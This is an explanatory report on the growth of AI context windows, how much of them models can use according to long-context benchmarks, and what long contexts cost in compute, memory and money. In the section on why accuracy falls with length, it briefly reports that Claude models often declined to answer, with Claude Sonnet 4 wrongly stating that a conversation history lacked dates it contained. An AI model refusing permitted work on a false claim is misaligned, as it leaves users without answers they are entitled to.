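| Record, with Llama 4 Scout | 32,000 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | about 80 | 2.0 |
| Record, without Scout or smaller developers | 32,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | about 80 | 1.0 |
| Google | 8,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,048,576 | about 220 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1,050,000 | about 4 | 2.5 |
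| Anthropic | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | about 2 | 2.0 |

Google accounts for nearly all of the very rapid growth in the first period. OpenAI's and Anthropic's context windows grew much more slowly then, but later caught up with Google's. Google's flagship window is now half as long as it was in May 2024, and the three companies' windows are within 5% of one another in length.

The starting date affects the measured growth rate almost as much as the choice of company does. If the record series, which tracks the longest window on the market, began with Claude 2 on 11 July 2023 instead of GPT-4 four weeks earlier, its growth to May 2024 would be about 31-fold a year instead of 80-fold.

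The typical model's context window grew fastest a little later, and less steeply. The median window among the 123 entries in Epoch AI's data was 16,000 tokens for models released in 2023, 128,000 for 2024 and 200,000 for early 2025. Windows have since grown further at Anthropic, where all four models in the current lineup have a million-token window. These include Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, which Anthropic recommends for simple high-volume work such as sorting messages. The company's overview lists several older models, including former flagships, at 200,000 tokens.

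Growth since 2024 has therefore consisted mostly of long windows becoming available in more models and to more customers. This matters to anyone who builds on these systems, but it doesn't bring the 100-million-token windows that Amodei and Patel discussed any closer.

Patel and Pope both put the level of the plateau too low. By early 2026, Google had offered context windows of a million tokens or more for about two years, and OpenAI for about one. But context windows did plateau at about a million tokens, and both men were right that this needs an explanation, for which cost is the leading candidate.

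### Claims above two million tokens

A few developers say their models have much longer windows, and whether the record is still rising depends on whether those models count. The best known is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with a stated window of 10 million tokens. Willison called that figure "claimed" when Meta released the model, and Scout fell far short of it on Epoch AI's tests of usable length. The tables above cover only advertised windows, so Scout's would qualify, but none of the three laboratories in the second table has followed with anything similar.

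The startup Subquadratic made the most widely reported claim of 2026, a context window of 12 million tokens. Dangel (2026), who runs the company, describes that figure in *Introducing SubQ* as a research result. The model that the company opened to a private beta on the day of the announcement is called SubQ 1M-Preview. As with Gemini 1.5, the research figure was about ten times the product's. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026) nevertheless suggests that customers would get 12 million tokens. Dangel also discusses what 50 million tokens would make possible, but announces no model of that length.

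In July another startup, Refiant, launched a group of models called Protea, the largest of which has a 10-million-token window. According to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026), the company says this is among the largest ever made publicly available. It would equal the record Scout set 15 months earlier.

The year's largest figure comes from 0G Labs, a developer of AI and blockchain software. Riley (2026) reports in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* that the company's model can draw on up to 120 million tokens, compared with a million for today's leading models. The model keeps a growing internal memory of the conversation and decides when to look something up in it, so the 120 million tokens are not an ordinary context window. This counts as context memory in the broad sense, but it is a different quantity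 from Astra's window, and the two shouldn't be compared directly.

Claims on this scale date back to at least August 2024, when the company Magic said it had trained a model called LTM-2-mini with a context of 100 million tokens (quoted in Willison, 2024). If this claim counts, the longest context window grew fiftyfold in the three months after Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 2 million tokens, then barely changed for more than two years. However, Magic announced that it had trained the model, which is different from offering it to users at that length.

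These claims are some evidence that small teams can build models that accept very long inputs and that the plateau isn't a hard technical limit, but they are weak evidence about growth. The figures come from companies that were looking for customers or investors, most of the models are much less widely used than those from the large laboratories, and it is easy to enlarge a context window if nobody checks how well the model uses it.

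### Linear, exponential or stepwise

Context windows have not grown linearly over the whole period. The context window of OpenAI's flagship model grew by an average of about 127,000 tokens a year between GPT-1 and Astra. If it had grown at that rate every year, GPT-3 would have had a window of nearly 250,000 tokens in 2020, over 100 times its actual size.

An exponential curve fits better but still misses badly at times. Context windows grew about 2.5-fold a year on average from GPT-1 to Astra. A curve with this rate passes almost exactly through OpenAI's 128,000 tokens in May 2024. But it gives about 30,000 tokens for November 2022, roughly seven times GPT-3.5's 4,096, and about 280,000 for April 2025, when GPT-4.1 had over a million, nearly four times as many. There is no obvious reason to expect it to fit the next few years any better.

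The growth of context windows is best described as a series of steps. OpenAI's window stayed at 4,096 tokens from mid-2021 until 2023, rose to 32,000 and then 128,000 within that year, spent most of the next year and a half between 128,000 and 200,000, jumped to a million in April 2025, and has effectively stayed there since. Anthropic's went straight from 200,000 to a million after nearly two years. Google's reached its peak by May 2024 and later shrank. Because the steps are multiples rather than fixed additions, an exponential curve is a reasonable average over many years. It is a poor guide to any particular two-year period, which is about the length most forecasts about context memory cover.

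Nesov's figure for three years in a job is 44 million tokens, about 42 times Astra's window. Counting from September 2026, windows would reach that length in autumn 2027 if they grew 30-fold a year, and in autumn 2030 if they grew at the long-run average of 2.5-fold a year. Another jump as large as the one in 2023 and 2024 would be enough on its own, whenever it came. If the plateau continues, no flagship window will reach that length. The past record alone gives little reason to prefer one of these dates to another.

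## How much of the window models can use

In mid-2025, most leading models fell below 80% accuracy on two demanding reading tests before their input reached 20,000 tokens, although nearly all had windows of 100,000 tokens or more. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could pick out the right one of eight similar passages almost without error in inputs of up to a million tokens. Usable length has therefore risen a great deal, while stated windows have hardly changed. The size of the increase depends on the test, and models do best when they have to find a passage rather than reason about it.

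### From one needle to eight

The simplest common test is the needle in a haystack. A tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long and unrelated text, then asks a question that only this sentence answers. Recent models score close to 100%. But *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a Chroma report with the same title as Lee's article, points out that the question and the needle usually have words in common, so a model can succeed by matching them.

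A test called NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the needle. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, a model must have learned that Kiasma is in Helsinki and must make the connection while it searches. About 72% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require such outside knowledge, so a wrong answer can come from missing knowledge as well as from the length of the text. Fiction.liveBench tests comprehension instead, with questions about stories of up to 192,000 tokens.

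The test that developers quote most often for long inputs is MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution. For example, a user might ask for many pieces of writing over a very long conversation. Eight are identical requests for a poem about lighthouses, and the assistant writes a different poem each time. Essays, letters and poems on other subjects come between them. At the end, the user asks to see the sixth lighthouse poem again.

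All eight poems fit the description, so the model can't pick out the right one by matching words. It has to find them, keep track of their order and reproduce the sixth. A program then compares the answer with the real sixth poem and gives a match ratio between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect copy. Reproducing the fifth poem instead would still score above 0, perhaps 0.1, because two poems about lighthouses share some text.

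The reported score is the average of these ratios, so it isn't quite the share of correct answers. If wrong poems score 0.1, an average of 78% means the model was right about 76% of the time. A model that found all eight poems and chose one at random would score about 21%, which is a useful baseline for the lower scores below.

### Epoch AI's 80%-accuracy length

Epoch AI combined two of these tests into one usable length per model. It used Fiction.liveBench and the easiest version of MRCR, which has two matching passages instead of eight. For each test, it fitted a straight line to the model's accuracy against the logarithm of input length:

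*A* = *a* − *b* log₁₀ *L*

Here *A* is accuracy in percent, *L* is input length, and *b* is the number of percentage points lost each time the input gets ten times longer. The line crosses 80% where log₁₀ *L* = (*a* − 80)/*b*. Epoch AI averaged the crossing points for the two tests.

The results had little to do with the size of the window.

| Model | Stated window (tokens) | 80%-accuracy length (tokens) | Share of window |
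|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4, best setting (Anthropic) | 200,000 | 10,562 | 5% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 (Google) | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

Scout's window was 50 times as long as o3's, but its usable length was only about 1/270 of o3's. The 464-token figure means that, on the fitted lines, Scout was already below 80% on inputs of a few thousand tokens, not that it could read only a few paragraphs. The other 9,990,000 tokens of its window were therefore of little use for tasks this hard.

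Epoch AI then estimated the trend over time in the same way as for windows. It found growth of about 3,000-fold a year (90% range: 200-fold to 20,000-fold), a hundred times its estimate for windows.

This rate is unreliable because the data cover just over eight months, from September 2024 to June 2025, and a few models have a large effect on the result. Repeating the fit on Epoch AI's published data gives 2,900-fold growth a year for all 30 frontier entries, but only about 430-fold without the four entries above 100,000 tokens.

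Those top entries are also the least certain. Suppose a model scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and loses five points with each tenfold increase in length. It reaches 80% at a million tokens. If it loses six points instead, it reaches 80% at about 316,000, so a one-point difference in slope changes the estimate by a factor of about three. The best models fall to 80% somewhere beyond 192,000 tokens, where Fiction.liveBench stops. Epoch AI says its extrapolation is less reliable there.

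Missing data add to the problem, because only 30 of the 56 models had results on both tests. For the rest, Epoch AI estimated the missing result from the other test, although the two tests agree only loosely (R² = 0.37). The table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro twice with the same version date, 25 March 2025, once with a usable length of 122,505 tokens and once with 13,643.

Usable length also depends on the test settings. Four models appear twice, once with what seems to be an allowance of 8,000 tokens for reasoning before the answer, and their usable length was four to eight times longer with it. Making the test harder has an even larger effect. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a usable length of nearly 877,000 tokens on Epoch AI's measure, but with eight matching passages it scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens.

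A rate of 3,000-fold a year couldn't have lasted. It would have taken Gemini's 877,000 tokens to 2.6 billion by June 2026, and usable length can't exceed the window. Epoch AI measured models becoming able to use more of the windows they already had. The measure is good evidence that this was happening quickly, but it doesn't show how long windows will become.

### Eight needles near a million tokens

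The eight-passage version of MRCR is a better guide to the period since then, because several developers have reported scores on it for inputs between about 512,000 and a million tokens. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives scores for Anthropic's models and Google's. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) gives Google's own result for Gemini 3 Pro. Other scores come from OpenAI's page on Astra and from Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5*, which takes them from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

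| Model | Date | Score near 1M tokens | Who ran the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 18.5% | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 26.3% | Google | Buntz |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 24.5% | Context Arena | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 78.3% | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | by Apr 2026 | 36.6% | OpenAI | Vellum |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by Apr 2026 | 32.2% | Anthropic | Vellum |
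| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 74.0% | OpenAI | Vellum |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by Sep 2026 | 73.8% | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 96.3% | OpenAI | OpenAI |

At the end of 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro accepted a million tokens, but at that length their scores were close to what random choice among the eight passages would give. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens, so its low score at a million was due to the length. Less than a year later, Astra scored 96.3% near a million tokens and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000.

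The scores aren't perfectly comparable. OpenAI corrected the test on 5 December 2025, after Google had published its result and before Anthropic ran Opus 4.6. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so some of the longest items exceeded Claude's million-token limit. Anthropic ran those with an internal setting that customers can't use, although it says leaving them out changes the score by less than one point. OpenAI reports the best score across all levels of reasoning effort.

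None of this could account for a rise from about 20% to 96%. But only some of the models have been checked independently. Context Arena, a site that runs the test on many companies' models, came within two points of Google's figure for Gemini 3 Pro. At shorter lengths, it measured 63.9% for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI had reported 70.0%. Astra's result comes from OpenAI itself. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long context.

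The largest fall in the table is from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, the score also fell on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, from 91.9% to 59.2%, even though Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming.

An Anthropic employee said publicly that the company was phasing MRCR out. He argued that the test piles up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long contexts, and said that Opus 4.7 did very well on long programming work inside the company. His comments may explain why Anthropic accepted Opus 4.7's lower score, but not what caused it. The cause is more likely a difference in training than a change in how the models reason, since Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% with a fixed reasoning allowance of 64,000 tokens and still scored 76.0% when it set its own reasoning length.

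These rises and falls support part of Amodei's argument. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had windows of the same length, yet one scored four times as high as the other. OpenAI's score rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in well under a year while its window stayed at about a million tokens. If the loss of quality in long contexts were a fixed property of the technology, scores shouldn't move this much. Opus 4.7 shows that a better model isn't automatically better at using long contexts, and that a developer can lose this ability by working on something else.

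Startups have reported results at greater lengths. eWeek's *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks* lists the company's own scores for SubQ: 83 on MRCR, against 78 for Opus 4.6, and 97% at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests. Astra has since passed SubQ's MRCR score. Subquadratic also claims 92% recall at 12 million tokens, but recalling planted facts is much easier than telling eight near-copies apart, and the company hasn't reported an MRCR score at that length.

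### Why accuracy falls with length

Chroma's report is the best-known evidence that long inputs make models perform worse. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept the question and the needle (the passage containing the answer) the same while adding surrounding text, and tested eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the needle resembled the question less. The models could answer the same questions in short texts, so the questions weren't too hard for them.

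Accuracy also depended on the kind of text. One question asked for the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate. Adding one similar sentence that didn't answer it, such as one about advice from a college professor, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Unexpectedly, all 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. The report doesn't explain why.

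In a more realistic experiment, models answered 306 questions about past conversations with a user. They received either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version, and reasoning before answering narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap was largest for the Claude models, often because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates needed to answer, although it did contain them.

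Chroma develops retrieval for AI applications, so it benefits if people believe that short, well-chosen inputs work better than long ones. It has published its code, which makes the results easier to check. More seriously, the experiments don't separate length from content. Hong and colleagues wrote needles that fit the main theme of the haystack, so a longer haystack also contained more sentences that resembled the answer.

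Two later experiments tried to separate them and came to opposite conclusions. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) describes the first, by Du and colleagues. They added filler to the input but blocked the model from attending to it, so the filler could not distract the model and only increased the distance between the relevant parts. Accuracy still dropped by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens, and Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance.

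Liu repeated this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found a similar loss of 11 to 18 percentage points. But Liu's comparison on a different task casts doubt on the conclusion. A small model had to recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from 32,000 tokens of text. It was right at least 96% of the time when the rest of the text was neutral filler visible to the model, but only about 50% of the time when the same filler was hidden. Hiding tokens leaves a long gap between positions that models never encounter in training, and this gap, rather than length itself, may lower accuracy.

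Liu's own explanation is competition for attention. If *s* is a token's score for matching the current query, then:

share of the evidence = e^(*s* of the evidence) ÷ sum of e^*s* over all tokens

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 12 and every neutral token has a score of 0. The evidence then has a weight of about 163,000, and each neutral token has a weight of 1. Among 30,000 neutral tokens, the evidence gets 84% of the attention. Adding one rival token with the same score as the evidence cuts this share to 46%, and adding a second cuts it to 31%. In one of the models Liu tested, errors rose steeply once the share fell below about 35%.

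Across 126,473 trials with five small models, the evidence's share of attention explained 35–58% of the variation in how much accuracy the models lost, while the logarithm of context length explained 2–8%. Four of the five models lost almost no accuracy when Liu filled the context with neutral text, but accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to 11–21% when the filler was statements in the same form as the evidence.

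This last result is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of the loss came from statements that gave the same key a different value, such as another secret code for the river. As Liu describes the task, nothing indicates which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. On inputs of up to 2,000 tokens with such a conflict, the models were right 25–52% of the time, roughly what guessing among a few candidates would give. Statements about other keys, which a careful reader could tell apart from the evidence, made very little difference. In MRCR, by contrast, the order of the poems always determines the answer, so errors there are real failures.

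Liu's experiment better supports the other half of its claim, that 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text can be harmless, though that may not hold at much greater lengths. In the invented example, a million neutral tokens would reduce the evidence's share to 14% even with no similar text present, unless the model also learned to score the evidence higher. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. For example, blank space lowered one model's exam score from 59% to 36% at 4,096 tokens. The evidence so far suggests that length and similar text both hurt performance, that similar text does more damage in retrieval, and that neither effect has a fixed size.

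### What near-perfect retrieval shows

Newer models still lose accuracy as inputs get longer, though the best lose much less. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on eight-passage MRCR fell from 91.5% to 73.8% between OpenAI's two longest input ranges, while Astra's fell only from 100% to 96.3%. Chroma's experiments used models from 2025 and earlier, so we can't infer from them how a model like Astra would do on long conversations or loosely worded questions.

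Astra's score shows that a model can now find one passage among a million tokens of dense text, even when the text is full of near-copies. This counts against the view that windows of that length are mostly unusable in practice. It also supports Nesov's forecast, since useful length on this test improved a great deal in 2026.

But finding a passage is only part of using a context. Anthropic also reports results on GraphWalks, which fills the window with links between points that have random names. In the easier version, the model lists the points that link directly to a given one. In the harder version, it lists every point exactly a certain number of steps away, so it has to use each answer to look for the next. Anthropic gives these scores for Opus 4.6:

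| Test | Up to about 256,000 tokens | Up to about 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight passages | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| GraphWalks, one step | 95.1% | 71.1% |
| GraphWalks, several steps | 61.5% | 41.2% |

At 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on problems that took one step and much less accurate on those that took several steps in sequence. Accuracy fell further at a million tokens, partly because a longer input means a larger network to search. Still, a forecaster who saw only the MRCR score would have overestimated how well the model could reason over the same amount of text. OpenAI's page on Astra has no GraphWalks result, so it isn't clear whether Astra's reasoning over long inputs has improved as much as its retrieval.

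Each MRCR question also specifies exactly what to find. Nobody asks Patel's video editor for the sixth conversation about pacing, and the useful lesson may be spread over thirty conversations, none of which states it. NoLiMa is a little closer to the editor's task, because the model has to recognize that a fact is relevant even though it shares no words with the question. Developers can also generate unlimited MRCR items automatically and train on them, and a model trained on this format may do worse on other kinds of search.

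The published MRCR scores only cover contexts up to about a million tokens, far short of the 44 million in Nesov's argument. The improvement since 2025 makes it more plausible that models could learn to use a context that long, but whether a developer builds such a model depends largely on the cost.

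## What long contexts cost in compute, memory and money

The leading labs don't publish enough about their current models for outsiders to calculate what a long context costs them. Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with a 128,000-token window, and the formulas for its compute and memory show how much of each a much longer window would require.

### Reading a long input

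A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with *P* parameters needs about 2*Pn* operations to process *n* tokens.

Attention adds to this. Comparing one query with one key takes about 2*d* operations across all the heads in a layer, where *d* is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token). Adding in the matching value takes another 2*d*. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so there are about *n*²/2 comparisons, or 2*dn*² operations per layer. For *L* layers:

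prefill operations ≈ 2*Pn* + 2*Ldn*²

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 405-billion-parameter version has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The formula gives 810 billion operations per token for the parameters, plus a total of about 4.1 million times *n*² for attention. The last column of the table shows the KV cache size, which the next part derives.

| Input (tokens) | Parameter operations (10¹⁵) | Attention operations (10¹⁵) | Attention's share | Effect of doubling the input | KV cache |
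|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 4% | × 2.1 | 4 GB |
| 128,000 | 104 | 68 | 39% | × 2.8 | 66 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 810 | 4,130 | 84% | × 3.7 | 516 GB |
| 10,000,000 | 8,100 | 413,000 | 98% | × 4.0 | 5.2 TB |
| 100,000,000 | 81,000 | 41,300,000 | 99.8% | × 4.0 | 52 TB |

Prefill compute grows almost linearly with input length for short inputs, where almost all the work comes from the parameters, and almost quadratically for very long ones, where most of it comes from attention. Most context windows now on sale fall between these extremes. The two contributions are equal at about 200,000 tokens. An input of a million tokens is 7.8 times as long as one of 128,000 and takes about 29 times as many operations.

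Measured times rise a little less steeply. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips needs about 60 seconds to read 128,000 tokens with this model and about 1,200 seconds to read a million. This 20-fold increase implies that the chips performed more operations per second on the longer input.

By splitting the input across 128 chips, the team cut the time for a million tokens to 77 seconds. This shortens the user's wait but doesn't lower the cost, because 128 chips for 77 seconds is about as much chip time as eight chips for 1,200 seconds. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental rate in Erdil's examples (*Inference economics of language models*, 2025), reading a million tokens costs about $5.30 and reading 128,000 costs about 27 cents, so the longer input costs 2.6 times as much per token.

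At the same rate, reading 10 million tokens would cost about $450, and reading 100 million about $45,000. About 900 readings of 100 million tokens would take as much computation as Meta used to train the model.

These costs matter less if the text builds up slowly and the model keeps its cache, because it then processes each token only once. Nesov estimates that three years in a job amounts to 44 million tokens, which would cost about $8,700 to read, or $8 a day. Computation is therefore a serious obstacle to reading huge inputs from scratch, but not to running a single AI worker that keeps its cache, where the main expense is storing the cache.

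### Keeping and rereading the cache

The size of the cache follows from what the model stores. For each token, every layer keeps a key and a value for each of its KV heads:

cache bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × *n*

Llama 405B has 126 layers and eight KV heads, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists a head size of 128. The cache stores a key vector and a value vector for each head in each layer. With two bytes per number, it takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token, or about half a megabyte. A million tokens need about half a terabyte (TB), and 100 million need about 52 TB.

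A small model can have an equally large cache. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, which needs 50 GB of cache for a context of 100,000 tokens, compared with 14 GB for its weights. That is again half a megabyte per token, although Llama 405B has nearly 60 times as many parameters. Llama 405B saves space by having 16 query heads share each set of keys and values. If every head had its own, as in the formula in *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024), the model would need over 8 MB per token. Cache size depends heavily on such design choices, so figures for Llama may be far off for a newer model.

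An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory on AI chips. A 100-million-token cache for Llama 405B would fill the HBM of about 645 H100s. Magic gave a figure of 638 per user when it announced its own long-context model, as quoted by Willison. Magic had an interest in making dense attention look expensive, but its arithmetic is sound.

At $2 per chip-hour, keeping that cache in fast memory would cost about $1,300 an hour. Nesov's 44 million tokens would take 284 chips and cost about $570 an hour, whether or not the model was writing anything. After about 15 hours, holding the cache would have cost more than reading all the text. For a million tokens, this would happen after 25 minutes.

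Memory also limits how fast a model can write. To produce a token, the chips must read the weights and the whole cache. A server can read each weight once and use it for many users' tokens. Erdil's formula for the ideal number of users compares how many operations a chip can perform with how many bytes it can read in the same time. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, Nvidia lists its new eight-chip server at 130 quadrillion 8-bit operations and 130 TB of memory reads per second, or 1,000 operations per byte. The server performs two operations per user with each byte of 8-bit weights, so about 500 users keep it fully occupied.

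Sharing doesn't help with the cache, because each user normally has a separate one. The server performs only 32 operations for each byte it reads from an 8-bit Llama cache, so about 97% of its arithmetic capacity is idle during those reads. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that attention during decoding stays limited by memory bandwidth however many users a server handles. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reports that the smaller Llama 3 70B has 140 GB of weights and needs 42 GB of cache for a 128,000-token text. The caches for just four such texts therefore take up more memory than the weights.

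Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 linked chips with 20.7 TB of HBM. With Llama 405B's weights loaded in 16-bit form, it has room for about 300 users with 128,000 tokens each, or 38 users with a million. Reading the full memory takes about 15 milliseconds in both cases, so users get tokens at roughly the same speed with either context length. But with a million tokens each, an eighth as many users share the cost of the rack, so the cost of generating a token rises roughly in proportion to context length once caches fill most of the memory.

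In long conversations and agent work, a model reads new material once and then refers to it for hours, so memory becomes the limit before computation does. Computation matters more when a model reads a long document to give a short answer. Pope and Amodei were both talking mainly about the cache, and the arithmetic for a dense model supports them.

### Memory per system

A cache has to fit in the fast memory of linked chips, so the amount of HBM in one system limits the size of the window. Nesov based the forecast on about 14 TB in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 in 2025 and an expected 147 TB in a Rubin Ultra system in 2028. Nvidia was still on course for that at its March 2026 conference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes a chip package with 1 TB of HBM and a new rack, Kyber, that holds 144 of them, for a total of 144 TB.

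The plan has looked less certain since. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) reported a claim by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that circuit board problems had delayed the rack to 2028. Nvidia replied only that its roadmap was intact. A delay to 2028 would still match Nesov's forecast.

A cut in memory would do more damage. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cited a report that Nvidia was testing versions with only 192 GB or 256 GB because it feared it couldn't buy enough HBM. Today's Rubin chip has 288 GB. A month later, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported that Nvidia was moving from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones, which would cut capacity by a third if nothing else changed. Nvidia hasn't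 confirmed any of these designs.

The table shows how many Llama 405B users each system could hold in memory. The last two rows scale the reported test versions up to the 144 packages in a Kyber rack.

| System | HBM | Users with 1 million tokens | Users with 44 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 (2025) | 14 TB | 25 | 0 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) | 20.7 TB | 38 | 0 |
| AMD Helios | 31 TB | 58 | 1 |
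| Kyber, as announced | 144 TB | 277 | 6 |
| Kyber with 256 GB per package | 37 TB | 69 | 1 |
| Kyber with 192 GB per package | 28 TB | 52 | 1 |

The figure for Helios, a rack from Nvidia's competitor AMD, comes from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. It also reports that Nvidia lowered the listed memory bandwidth of its Vera Rubin rack from 1,580 to 1,400 TB per second. Capacity stayed the same, but a model that fills the memory will generate text about 11% more slowly than it would have at the earlier bandwidth.

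*Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes plans for systems that span several racks, including a Rubin Ultra version called NVL576. If that number counts packages, as it does in the name of the 144-package Kyber rack, such a system would have about 110 TB even with the smallest memory under test. Nvidia could then reach the total Nesov expected, or come close, by linking more chips, but the customer would have to pay for four times as many.

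### The memory shortage

Nvidia is reconsidering its designs because memory is scarce. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) describes a worsening HBM shortage that has put 2027 supply in question and gives memory makers more power over prices. In November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company's commitments to suppliers had risen from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

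Contracts of this size give memory makers a reason to build factories, so they are evidence that supply will grow. They also show how much the largest buyer is willing to spend to secure its share. The shortage is separate from the slow long-term progress in DRAM that Noosphere89 pointed to, and it may be temporary. Until it eases, it has the same effect on anyone who wants longer contexts at today's prices.

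Caches that nobody is using can be kept in cheaper memory. Suppose a provider moves a user's million-token Llama cache to ordinary storage overnight and can load it back at 100 GB per second. The user waits about five seconds in the morning, much less than it would take to process the million tokens again. But the cache can't stay in storage while the model writes, because loading it again for each new token would take another five seconds. *PackKV* likewise reports that moving caches to a computer's main memory saves chip memory but substantially reduces speed.

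Providers can also save memory by storing shared material once, so that a thousand users asking about the same manual can all use one cache. Singh points out that this sharing leaves the model's answers unchanged but saves only memory capacity, not bandwidth. It also saves little memory for an assistant whose value lies in remembering one person's work.

Nvidia has also tried to use less HBM by designing a chip for prefill alone. Prefill mostly needs computation, so the chip could use slower memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, the original design, called Rubin CPX, had 128 GB of cheaper graphics memory, about a tenth of the standard chip's bandwidth and 60% of its computing power. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin CPX soll nun doch Anfang 2027 kommen* (2026) reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo now expects the chip in early 2027 with 288 GB of HBM instead, which would add to the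 demand for HBM.

### Training at long lengths

Developers also have to train a model on long texts before it can use them well. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) reports that Meta did this for Llama 3 in six stages, raising the context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and using about 800 billion tokens of text. Training takes roughly three times as many operations as reading the same text, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each weight. On that basis, the six stages took at most 8% of Meta's total training computation.

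The same amount of text in million-token pieces would have taken about 31% of the total compute, and in 10-million-token pieces 2.7 times as much as Meta used for the whole model. Patel raised with Amodei the question of whether longer texts leave room for fewer examples. They do, because a dense model of this size needs about six times as much compute per token in a million-token text as in one of 8,000 tokens, so the same compute covers about a sixth as much text.

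A developer might not need 800 billion tokens for the longest stage, and few natural documents are long enough to fill its context. But RL, which Nesov relies on to teach models to use long contexts, involves many attempts at each task, and the model has to write each attempt token by token while rereading its cache. Training is a significant but manageable expense at a context length of a million tokens, but at 10 million and beyond it could be a bigger obstacle than serving the model, because the developer has to pay for training before it has any customers.

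### What prices show

The published prices of current models suggest that long inputs cost providers more per token. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges twice as much for all of the input and 1.5 times as much for the output. An input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises the price to $5.44. The longest possible input, 922,000 tokens, costs $18.44, which is 14 times the price of 128,000 tokens for 7.2 times the length. The same increase in length would increase the computation for Llama 405B about 25-fold.

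The surcharge is not a reliable measure of OpenAI's costs. Anthropic charged the same multiples, 2 and 1.5, for Claude Sonnet 4 inputs above 200,000 tokens, and so did Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Willison. Three companies with different models and, in part, different chips are unlikely to have exactly the same cost curve. They more likely copied one another or settled on round numbers.

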